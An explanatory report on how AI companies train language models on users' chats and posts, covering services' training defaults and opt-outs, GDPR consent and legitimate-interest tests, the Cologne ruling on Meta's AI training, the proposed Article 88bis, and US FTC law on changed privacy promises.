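# Training language models on user data: how privacy policy changes are announced, read and judged

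## How users' words become training data, and how users are told

Companies that run chatbots, social networks and office software use some of their users' data to train language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. User data means what people type, upload, say, rate or post while using a service, and the replies they receive. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using example text so that the model predicts or answers better. A company tells users about this use of their data in a training notice, which may be a clause in a privacy policy, a pop-up, an e-mail or a help page.

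Much of the law on these notices comes from the European Union and the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. They must have a legal ground for every use of personal data and clearly explain that use to the person concerned. National regulators enforce the GDPR and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

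The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In privacy cases, it often compares what a company promised its users with what the company did.

### From the chat box to the training set

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help with a letter to the landlord and attaches the lease. The company stores the question, the lease and the reply. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the record for its chatbot Gemini can also include the type of device, the user's general location, material from connected apps, and the intermediate steps the model took to reach its answer.

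The retention period, which is how long a company keeps a user's chats, depends on the company and the user's settings. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses, under the 2025 changes in its *Updates to our consumer terms*. Google still keeps temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, for 72 hours, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps them for up to 30 days.

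The company then decides which chats it may train on. In the older version of its Copilot app, Microsoft leaves out people who are under 18, have not signed in, use work accounts or have opted out, as well as everyone in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. Our tenant's letter moves to the next step only if none of these exclusions applies.

Chats that pass go through filters. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers and addresses from the text and blurs faces in pictures. Anthropic cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID and applies tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* is vaguer, mentioning only "steps to reduce the amount of personal information". Cutting the link to an account doesn't remove names from the text, and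 a lease contains at least two, so much depends on how well the text filters work. None of the three explanations gives an error rate for the filters.

A person may also read the chat. Google passes a subset of Gemini chats to trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors. They judge whether the reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve later models. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the conversation. OpenAI says its staff and contractors may open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these uses.

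The remaining data can enter a training set. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides model development into preparing data, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model further using example conversations and judgments about which answers are better. Chats and ratings suit post-training well because they already have the form of a request and a response, but OpenAI says only that different information may be used at different stages.

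A trained model consists of adjusted numbers, and it does not look the letter up when it answers someone else. Anthropic stresses that models "do not store text like a database". That is a fair description, but models can still reproduce pieces of their training text. Microsoft tests for this and filters for it, and Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data it may have picked up. A tenant who deletes the chat or opts out early enough can keep it out of the training set. Doing so later does not remove what a finished model has learned, and both OpenAI and Microsoft describe their opt-outs as covering new conversations only.

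Some chats can be used for training even when the user's main setting doesn't allow it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, pressing thumbs up or down in Claude sends the company the entire conversation, which it may keep for up to five years and train on. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses to detect misuse. In Gemini, giving feedback also sends Google the user's chats from the last 24 hours, even if the user has told Google not to save activity.

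### What companies want, and from where

Published text seldom shows what people ask a chatbot for or where the answers fall short. OpenAI says models improve through "exposure to real-world problems and data". Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* explains more concretely that a model can learn colloquial phrases and local references from conversations, and that a large pool of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shows which responses people find useful. Google adds that chats help it learn which of its models should handle which request.

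The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, agrees that AI tools tend to become more accurate and useful as they train on more information, and says that users should always be able to opt out (*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training*, 2026). It is harder to say how much user chats in particular contribute. In these explanations, OpenAI and Microsoft claim a benefit but don't quantify it.

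Companies draw on several kinds of user data and do not treat them alike:

- Chats include the user's prompts and the model's replies, typed or spoken. Google uses typed Gemini chats by default but leaves the use of audio and live video recordings off until the user turns it on.
- Uploads are files and images that the user adds to a chat. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but text that the user copies from there into the conversation counts as part of the chat.
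- Ratings usually bring the surrounding conversation with them, as described above.
- Public posts matter most at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta trains on public content from its products as well as on people's interactions with its AI features.
- Content in work tools covers documents, e-mails and spreadsheets. Microsoft does not train its foundation models (the large general-purpose models underneath its products) on prompts, replies or files from Copilot in Word, Excel and its other Microsoft 365 apps for home users.

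Any of these can contain information about other people. The landlord named in the lease, for example, never opened the chatbot or saw a notice. Naidu (2025) found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

### Consumer and business accounts

The default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. Most large consumer chatbots are opt-out, meaning the company trains on the user's data unless the user acts to stop it. Business products are usually opt-in, meaning the company doesn't train on the customer's data unless the customer allows it. OpenAI does not train by default on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from the API that other companies' software uses to call its models, but these customers can choose to share data. Anthropic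 trains on commercial customers' chats only if they join a partner programme, send feedback or otherwise opt in.

This is partly because a law firm's chats contain its clients' secrets and a hospital's contain patients' records, which an individual employee is not entitled to give away. The GDPR calls the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data the controller, and a supplier that handles the data on its instructions the processor. Anthropic describes itself as a processor for its commercial customers. A processor that trained its own models on such data without permission would be using it for its own purposes, and would be responsible for that use as a controller. Commercial pressure is another reason, since a large customer can negotiate its contract or switch suppliers, while a consumer gets standard terms.

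A paid account can still be a consumer account. Anthropic, for example, applies its consumer rules to Claude Pro and Claude Max subscriptions. If an employee pastes a work document into a personal account, consumer rules therefore apply to that document, regardless of any agreement between the employer and the same supplier.

Some products that businesses buy are exceptions and train on user data by default. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which records the wording on suppliers' own pages, covered 27 tools in early December 2026. It listed 15 that train by default, 9 that do not and 3 that depend on a setting. The 15 include the customer-service agent Intercom Fin and the developer tool LangSmith.

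### Where the defaults stood in late 2026

The default is not obvious for some of the best-known services. Copilot is the clearest case, because published lists contradict each other. AI Policy Log lists it among the tools that do not train on user data by default, while James (2026), in *How To Stop AI Companies From Training On Your Data*, lists it among those that collect conversations to improve their responses.

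Microsoft's own text shows that the conflict arises because there are two Copilot apps. In the version released on 18 August 2026, Microsoft does not train foundation models on prompts, responses or the contents of files, and it lists no training switch among that version's privacy controls. In the older app, Microsoft still trains on conversations unless the user belongs to an excluded group or has opted out. A list that describes the older app was right until August but is now wrong for anyone who has updated. The newer commitment covers only foundation models, so it leaves open whether Microsoft trains smaller models, such as filters, on the same chats.

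The table counts Claude as training by default because existing users had to opt out. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that the switch was already on in the pop-up they saw in 2025, and they had to uncheck it. Anthropic's own wording, that it uses chats if "you choose to allow us", sounds like opt-in.

Whether Meta offers users a way to object to AI training on their data depends on where they live. BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?*, a summary with sources from June 2026, describes an objection form for people in the EU, Britain and Brazil and no general opt-out elsewhere. Users without the form can still delete their posts and AI chats. Meta said it would not use deleted ones for future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

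The rows for Siri and for Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, are based on secondary sources, so they are less well supported than the others. The Siri row uses AI Policy Log's entry for Apple Intelligence, Apple's wider set of AI features.

| Service | Default for consumers | Opt-out | Source and date checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trains on chats and uploads | Yes, in settings or the privacy portal | OpenAI, 13 March 2026; OpenAI, 2 December 2026 |
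| Claude | Trains on chats and coding sessions; switch preset to on | Yes, at sign-up or in settings | Anthropic, August 2026; MacRumors, August 2025, for the preset |
| Gemini | Trains on saved activity of users aged 18 or over; audio and live recordings excluded | Yes, by turning off "Keep activity" | Google, July 2026; Google, 26 October 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot, new app | Does not train foundation models | No switch, as chats are already excluded | Microsoft, 10 September 2026 |
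| Microsoft Copilot, older app | Trains on chats and uploads, with excluded groups and countries | Yes, in settings | Microsoft, 3 December 2026 |
| Meta AI | Trains on public posts and AI chats | Objection form in the EU, Britain and Brazil; no general opt-out elsewhere | Meta, undated; BAA Atlas, June 2026 |
| Grok | Trains on user data | Yes | AI Policy Log, 2 December 2026; James, 28 September 2026, for the opt-out |
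| Siri (Apple Intelligence) | Does not train on user data | Not needed under this default | AI Policy Log, 2 December 2026 |

### The documents and their readers

A user who wants to check one of these rows has to know which document to open. The Microsoft Services Agreement, the Copilot Terms of Use and the Microsoft Privacy Statement all apply to someone who signs in to Copilot with a personal account, and Microsoft also publishes help articles. Other companies have similar sets of documents. The privacy policy is the standing public document on what personal data the company collects and what it does with it. The terms of service are the contract, and they often include a licence to use the user's content. Help pages explain settings in plainer language, and the company can rewrite them quickly. An in-app message, such as a pop-up, reaches people who would never look for the other three.

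The company's lawyers, the user and the regulator each read these documents for a different purpose. The lawyers need the text to cover everything the company does now and may do next year, which favours broad verbs such as "improve" and "develop". The user mostly wants to know whether the company will train on a particular chat and where to find the setting that controls this. A regulator often reads the documents after a complaint and compares them with each other, with the screen the user saw and with what the company actually does.

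Google's main notice for Gemini says that Google uses data to "maintain and improve our services" and that such uses extend to its generative AI models. A lawyer will find that sufficient, but the plain statement that saved activity goes into "training generative AI models" came much further down in the August 2026 version of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, in an answer about one setting.

The documents in a stack also change at different times. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, compared the July and September 2026 versions of Microsoft's privacy statement. In the July version, Microsoft said that Copilot conversations could help train its models in some markets "unless you opt out". By September Microsoft had deleted that sentence, and the explicit commitment not to train foundation models on Copilot chats appeared in its help articles.

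## Choosing a legal ground in Europe: consent or legitimate interest

A company that trains on the posts or chats of people in the EU has to choose its legal ground before it writes the training notice, because the ground determines what the notice must offer. If the company relies on consent, it can start training only after the user agrees. If it relies on legitimate interest, it can start without the user's agreement, but it must be able to show that users' rights don't outweigh its reasons for training, and users have a right to object.

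Article 6 of the GDPR also lists contracts, legal obligations, vital interests (such as saving someone's life) and public tasks. Every user accepts terms of service, but the contract ground covers only what the company must do to deliver the service, and a chatbot can answer a question without training on it afterwards. ChatGPT, for example, still works for people who have switched training off. The other three grounds have little to do with a commercial chatbot or social network.

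### What counts as consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Users who would lose their accounts by refusing do not consent freely, so a company can't normally make training a condition of the service. Consent is not specific if one button covers training, advertising and the terms of service. To give informed consent, users must know at least which company wants their data, why it wants the data, and that they can withdraw consent later. The company must be able to prove that each user consented, and must make consent as easy to withdraw as it was to give.

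Consent under the GDPR must be "unambiguous", which is the difficult requirement for policy changes. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, rule out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent. The EU Court of Justice applied this rule to a pre-ticked cookie box in its 2019 Planet49 judgment. A switch preset to "on", such as the one MacRumors saw in Claude's 2025 pop-up, works like a pre-ticked box, so a company that uses such a switch in Europe needs a legal ground other than consent.

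Many policies state that users accept changes by continuing to use the service. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected this method in its 2020 guidelines on consent, because merely continuing to use a service is not an active choice. Suppose a social network e-mails its users about a new policy and a million of them log in the next day. Some have read the e-mail and agree with the change. Others dislike it but don't want to lose their photos and contacts, and many never opened the e-mail. The company can't tell from the logins who has agreed. A statement that continued use means acceptance may still affect the contract between the company and its users, but it does not give the company consent to train on their data.

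A company that properly asks for consent gets less data, because it can train only on data from users who actively agree. Those users may also write differently from everyone else. If they later withdraw consent, the company must leave their data out of any further training. Many AI providers have preferred to rely on legitimate interest, although lawyers have disputed whether that ground can support training, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes.

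### The three steps of legitimate interest

Article 6(1)(f) lets a company use personal data when this is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the person's interests or fundamental rights override it. The EU Court of Justice divides the test into three steps, which the Board applied to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024. The Irish Data Protection Commission had requested the opinion that September to get a clear, common position across Europe, according to a later Cologne judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that brought the case. The Board accepted that legitimate interest can support both developing and running a model. It did not approve any particular company's training, and left national regulators to assess that case by case.

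The company begins by naming a lawful interest, which the Board says must be real, not speculative, and stated clearly and precisely. Developing a chatbot to assist users is one of the Board's examples. A commercial interest can also count, as the EU Court of Justice accepted in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' data to sponsors for money. Most companies should pass this step, but one that describes its purpose only as "improving our services" will have trouble with the next, because nobody can judge which data is necessary for such a vague aim.

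Necessity means that training on the data serves the aim and that no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. The Board also looks at how much personal data the company uses. If a social network wants its model to understand Catalan slang, it should consider licensed text, synthetic text written by another model, posts stripped of names, or posts from volunteers. A chatbot maker must explain why it needs whole conversations from all its users when a sample, or only the answers that users rated, might be enough. Because published figures on how much user chats improve models are lacking, a regulator can't easily compare the full collection with a smaller one.

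The last step is the weighing. On the users' side, the Board considers what the data reveals, how the company obtained it and what could happen to people as a result, such as a model repeating someone's phone number to a stranger. It also considers reasonable expectations, meaning what people could expect to happen to their data. These depend on:

- whether the data was public, and whether the person even knows it is online;
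- the relationship between the person and the company;
- the kind of service and the setting in which the company collected the data;
- what people might later use the model for.

The Board also warns that giving users the information the GDPR requires, or mentioning the training in the privacy policy, is not enough on its own to show that users can reasonably expect it. Leaving the information out, however, can count against the company.

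Public posts and private chats can lead to different results under this test. The author of a public post knows that strangers can read it, but someone who posted holiday pictures in 2012 had no reason to expect a company to train language models on them. People type chats in private and often write about their health, their money or somebody else, like the landlord in the earlier example. But they know they are using an AI system, and may well guess that its maker trains on what they type. A chatbot company can therefore have a stronger argument about users' expectations than a company that trains on public posts, even though the possible harm is greater.

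Safeguards can help the company pass the balancing test. The Board suggests masking personal details, leaving some sources out, waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and explaining the training through e-mails or media campaigns. Such measures count in the company's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. An opt-out form that stops the training use for everyone who submits it, without asking for reasons, can qualify because it goes further than Article 21. Under that article, users who object must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may carry on if it has compelling reasons.

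### Opt-in, or notice with an objection

noyb, a Vienna privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, argues that Meta needs opt-in consent. Pesch, in *AI hot mess*, a law professor's critical account of the German litigation, dates the start of the dispute to June 2024. Meta had e-mailed users about a policy change, and noyb announced complaints in 11 EU countries. In May 2025 noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and said it was considering a European class action.

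The case for opt-in is strongest on necessity. Meta can ask every user and train only on the posts of those who agree, which is plainly less intrusive than taking everyone's. An objection form puts the work on the user, so Meta also gets the data of people who made no choice because they missed the notice, misunderstood it or gave up halfway through the form.

noyb also relies on the EU Court of Justice's judgment of July 2023 on Meta's advertising. The court held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and that their interests prevailed over Meta's. noyb sees no reason why training a general-purpose model should be easier to justify. The comparison has a limit, because advertising needs a profile of each person, whereas a model is meant to learn patterns from many people's writing. Still, users had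 at least heard of targeted advertising when the court decided that they couldn't be expected to put up with it.

According to Pesch, Meta had no process for people to object to the use of their personal data in other people's posts, whether or not they had an account. Meta said on its information page in September 2025 that even if a user objected, it might still train on details about them in other people's public posts. Requiring account holders to opt in would not fully solve this, because someone who posts a group photo can't consent for everyone in it.

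Meta's first argument is that it uses adults' public posts, which anyone can already read, and leaves out private messages between friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI. It says it wants models that reflect Europeans' "cultures, languages and history", and people who volunteer their data might not be representative enough for that. Meta also doesn't need its models to contain information about any particular individual. People who don't want their data used can object, and Meta tells them about the objection form before training begins.

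Pesch accepts that one can credit Meta with giving its users more say than its rivals did. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that Grok was training on their tweets by default, and LinkedIn reportedly trained on user data before it updated its privacy policy. Companies that copy personal data from the open web often give people no way to object. If a court stopped only the company that had sent a notice, others might conclude that it is safer not to send one.

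Opinion 28/2024 goes against noyb's broadest claim, since the Board accepts legitimate interest as a possible ground for training. It also weakens Meta's reliance on its notices, because the Board does not treat a notice as proof of what users expect. Much of the remaining dispute is about facts. Nobody has shown how much worse a model trained only on volunteers' posts would be, and Pesch doubts that even Meta knows whether social media data will substantially improve its models. If the gain is small, Meta's interest carries less weight against the interests of its users.

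### The Cologne decision

A German court considered these arguments within two weeks in May 2025. Meta had announced in April that it would train on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and on their interactions with its AI. It had postponed an earlier plan after the Irish regulator intervened. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reported. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day (15 UKl 2/25). Users had until 26 May to object, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), and Meta began training on 27 May.

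The court found for Meta on all three steps. It treated developing and marketing an AI assistant as a sufficiently precise economic interest, and referred to the EU's AI Act, whose recitals acknowledge that developers need huge amounts of data. On necessity, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Meta credibly showed that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and that they were less suitable. The court also accepted that a model for European users needs broad, representative European text. This is a fairly generous reading of necessity. It addresses the suggestion that Meta could do without personal data, but is a weaker response to noyb's point that Meta could ask users first.

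The court relied heavily on safeguards when it weighed the competing interests. Meta removes direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers. It trains only on posts that are already public, so the court thought it less serious if a model later repeated them. Users could also object or make their posts private. According to Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's briefing that strongly approves of the ruling, the court thought that an average user could object easily and that six weeks from the notification was enough time to decide.

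#### Older posts

The court held that users could expect anything they posted from 26 June 2024 onward to be used for AI training, because Meta had told them of its intention by then. Taylor Wessing concludes that a company should tell users explicitly about training, since people usually overlook a general reference in a privacy policy.

That leaves up to twenty years of earlier posts by people who had received no such warning. The court nevertheless rejected the application as a whole, so users' expectations can't have justified training on those posts. The justification must have come from the safeguards, above all the chance to object before training began. That chance gives some protection to a person who still uses Facebook, but much less to someone who stopped logging in years ago, left their posts public and never saw the notice.

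The date is open to question. Pesch calls the June 2024 e-mail cryptic and describes having to click through a maze of documents to find the plan. Meta also postponed the training that month, so someone who had followed the news and posted in the autumn of 2024 had reason to believe that the plan was on hold.

#### Special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data on health, beliefs, political opinions, sexuality and similar matters unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Legitimate interest, a legal ground under Article 6, is not an exception, so a company that relies on it to train on such data must also satisfy Article 9.

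The court applied the exception for public data to what users publish about themselves. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that an average user who mentions an illness in a public post must know that anyone can read it and that search engines can find it. Using what people publish about others, such as a post about a friend's depression, is harder to justify because the friend has published nothing. Here the court drew on the EU Court of Justice's case law on search engines and held that the Article 9 ban takes effect only when the friend asks for the data to be removed from the post or the training set. It also reasoned that Meta was not targeting any individual, and that reading Article 9 very broadly would work against the aims of the AI Act.

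According to heise online, the judges were not entirely sure about this part, and it is probably the weakest in the ruling. A company can't remove a fact from a finished model as easily as a search engine can stop showing a link when someone complains. The friend may also never learn that the post exists. Pesch objects that the court in effect allowed Meta to use special category data on the basis of legitimate interest, which the GDPR does not provide for.

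#### The claim about combined data

The consumer organisation also argued that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set violated the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms. The Act forbids Meta to combine personal data from different services without consent. The court read this ban as covering only targeted linking of the same person's data across services, which Meta was not doing when it put de-identified posts into an unstructured collection.

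#### What the ruling decides

In urgent proceedings, a German court reviews the case only briefly and can accept sworn written statements instead of full evidence. Loschelder notes that the ruling is final, but it decides only whether to stop the training provisionally. A court that hears the full case can reach a different result, and other courts don't have to follow the Cologne ruling. Only the EU Court of Justice's interpretation of the GDPR is binding across the EU.

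On 27 June 2025, SOMI, a Dutch foundation, asked a second German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, to halt the same training. The court dismissed the application as inadmissible on 12 August because SOMI had known about the plans since April and had waited too long. Its decision adds no support for the view that the training is lawful. Pesch finds the reasoning odd because the court faulted SOMI for not challenging the plan, when SOMI's complaint was about training that had already begun.

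Pesch criticizes the Cologne court's handling of the evidence as much as its legal reasoning. The judges relied on statements by a Meta product director that, according to two people who attended the hearing, did not meet the formal requirements for sworn statements. They also gave weight to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before, which cited no provision of the GDPR. The judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model that Meta was training, although the risk to users depends partly on what other people can do with that model. Pesch also thinks the court paid too little attention to children who have signed up with a false age.

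The two witnesses also said that the judges had leaned the other way during the hearing, at least on the Digital Markets Act, and had suggested delaying the training by two or three months. One of the witnesses was involved on the claimants' side, and the three-page official minutes don't record the discussion. Pesch acknowledges that judges may change their minds after a hearing. The points about evidence are more damaging, because a full trial would examine them.

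The Hamburg data-protection regulator also changed its approach after the ruling. At the hearing it had expressed serious concerns and announced steps to stop the training in Germany, but it dropped those steps in favour of a consistent European position.

The decision gives a chatbot maker limited help. The court relied on the posts being public, both when it weighed the interests and when it applied Article 9, but someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot has not made them public. Pesch points out that the judgment assumed people's conversations with Meta's AI were public, although Meta's privacy policy is not limited to public conversations. The chatbot maker does gain one argument from the court's suggestion that transparency requirements may be lower when training improves a product people already use, because they are more likely to expect it. Meta, by contrast, was building a separate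 model that it planned to market independently of Facebook.

### New purposes for old data

Older material raises another question that a company has to answer whichever ground it prefers. Under the GDPR, a company collects personal data for stated purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) sets out how to judge whether a new purpose is compatible. Take the tenant's letter and lease from the first section, and suppose the company stored them to provide the chatbot and now wants to train on them:

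- The link between the purposes is fairly close if the company wants to improve the same chatbot, and weaker if it is building a model to sell to other businesses.
- The context was a private request for help, made by a customer who wanted an answer.
- The data includes names, an address and a rent. Special category data, such as a disability mentioned in the letter, would make the company's position much harder.
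- The consequences for the tenant are probably small, but a model could repeat details of the dispute.
- Safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, count in the company's favour.

No single factor decides whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, and the GDPR does not assign the factors weights. They overlap with those weighed under legitimate interest, so a company that has done one assessment properly already has most of the material for the other. A recital to the GDPR states that a compatible use needs no separate legal ground, but relying on that alone would be risky for training on years of private chats, because a regulator would question whether the use is compatible.

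A company cannot rely on the compatibility test if it originally collected the data on the basis of consent. A user who allowed an app to keep voice recordings for speech recognition agreed only to that use. The company has to ask for consent again before training a chatbot on the recordings, unless a law specifically permits the new use. In every case, Article 13 of the GDPR requires the company to tell users about a new purpose before using their data for it.

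A company can avoid most of these difficulties by training only on what people post or type after a clear notice. It can't use data from before the notice, but it no longer has to argue that someone in 2012 should have foreseen language models.

### The proposed article on AI

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, training under the Commission's version would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and companies would have to limit the data they use, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object.

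The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. They favoured allowing AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service. That position is consistent with Opinion 28/2024. They were much more critical of another proposal, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data.

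The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, rejected Article 88c outright in its April 2026 draft. A draft of 21 May brought back language suggesting that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest (Tar and Newman, 2026, *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that what remained of the Commission's reforms had largely moved into recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding as articles are. By the autumn the provision was an article again, numbered 88bis.

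The GDPR applies the same rules to every technology, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that a special permission for AI would break with this principle, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real people's data. Germany pushed hardest for further changes to the GDPR, which Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark also sought.

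The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October 2026 but adopted a position on 21 October, in document 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had wanted a prior assessment of the effects, among other things, according to government sources cited in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Its vote was therefore not for stricter limits on training.

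#### What the Council's text would change

Under Article 88bis, as KIberblick summarises it, a company may rely on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), rather than consent, to process personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all such processing, whatever its legal ground.

A separate exception would cover special category data. A company could not deliberately collect such data for training, but it could train on a dataset that incidentally contained some. It would have to delete any it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would give social networks stronger legal support than the Cologne court's analogy with search engines.

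Chatbots raise a harder problem, because people volunteer this kind of information all the time. An earlier draft from Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, did not apply the exception to data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. If the final law does the same, a company that trains on chats will need another way to satisfy Article 9, most likely explicit consent.

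The Council kept the definition of personal data but added a rule on pseudonymised data. A recipient who can't identify the people behind such data would not have to treat it as personal data. This could help a developer that buys conversations from another company, but not the company that collected them and still knows whose they are.

#### noyb's objection and the Council's answer

In noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, Schrems called the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb reads Article 88bis as a general permission, under which the law would assume that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data in the context of AI. The permission would cover data typed into social networks decades ago and data about people who were never the company's customers. When an earlier draft leaked in September, noyb had already argued in *KI* (2026) that companies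 would no longer have to weigh interests case by case, and that any weighing would nearly always favour AI.

noyb also dismisses the safeguards. The Council added references to Article 21 and to Article 24, which requires companies to put suitable technical and organisational measures in place, but both articles apply to AI training already.

KIberblick argues that the weighing of interests stays, because Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes it. On this reading, the new article would mainly settle that AI training can be a legitimate interest. A company would pass this first step more easily but would still have to show necessity and win the weighing. If KIberblick is right about the reference, noyb's claim that training would automatically be lawful goes too far.

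noyb is on firmer ground with the safeguards, since repeating an existing duty adds no protection. The change may even leave users with less than the Commission had offered. Its version included an unconditional right to object, while Article 21 lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds.

The Council has responded publicly in general terms. Its announcement mentioned "clarifications on the lawful ground" for processing and the need to maintain appropriate safeguards. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, as saying the package would reduce paperwork "while maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". Neither statement addresses noyb's point about the safeguards.

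The package's provisions on legitimate interest are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, have more than 1,500 amendments to work through and disagree about the purpose of the reform. Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection. Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, companies that train on Europeans' data without consent must still justify it under the existing three-step test.

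## Changing an earlier promise under United States law

A company that trains on Europeans' chats must justify doing so even if it never promised anything about them, whereas in the United States a company is more likely to get into trouble for breaking a promise. Specific federal laws protect data from children under 13, medical records and some other kinds of information, and some states regulate what a notice must contain. For most other data, the FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

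Judging companies by their promises can reward vagueness. A chatbot maker that wrote "we may use your information to improve our services" in 2023 is freer to train on that year's chats than a rival that wrote "we will never train on your conversations".

### Deception and unfairness

The FTC's test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement, which the law firm Spencer Fane summarises in its briefing *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect people's choices, such as whether to ask a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

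A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

The FTC needs the unfairness test for some policy changes. Suppose a company promised in 2023 not to train on chats, kept its word for three years and then published a new policy allowing it. The company could argue that it told the truth both times. Under the unfairness test, the FTC can look at what happened to the people who typed their chats under the old promise. They can't avoid the new use if nobody tells them about it. Whether training injures them substantially is harder to say, and may depend on what the chats contain and whether the model repeats any of it.

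### Old data and new data

The FTC first applied these tests to a changed privacy policy in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses to parents, promised on its website not to sell, rent or loan their personal information without explicit consent. It also promised to tell them about material changes to its practices. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), in April 2003 the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed such sharing unless customers opted out. It did not otherwise notify them, and it kept renting out data collected under the earlier policy until about 1 July.

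The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking its promise not to share, and again for failing to announce the change. It charged the company with unfairness for applying the new policy to information it had already collected. According to the FTC's analysis of the settlement (2004), the injury included unwanted direct mail. That is a fairly low bar for "substantial" injury, which makes the case easier to apply to training.

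Under the order that settled the case, Gateway could not apply a material change to information collected before it posted the new policy unless the customer gave "express affirmative ('opt-in') consent". For information collected afterwards, it could offer an opt-out instead, provided it didn't misrepresent what it was doing. The company also gave up the $4,608 it had earned.

Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law, so no court decided whether the FTC's reading of Section 5 was right. The order bound only Gateway and was due to expire on 10 September 2024. Other companies still have reason to follow it, because it shows what the FTC may demand of them.

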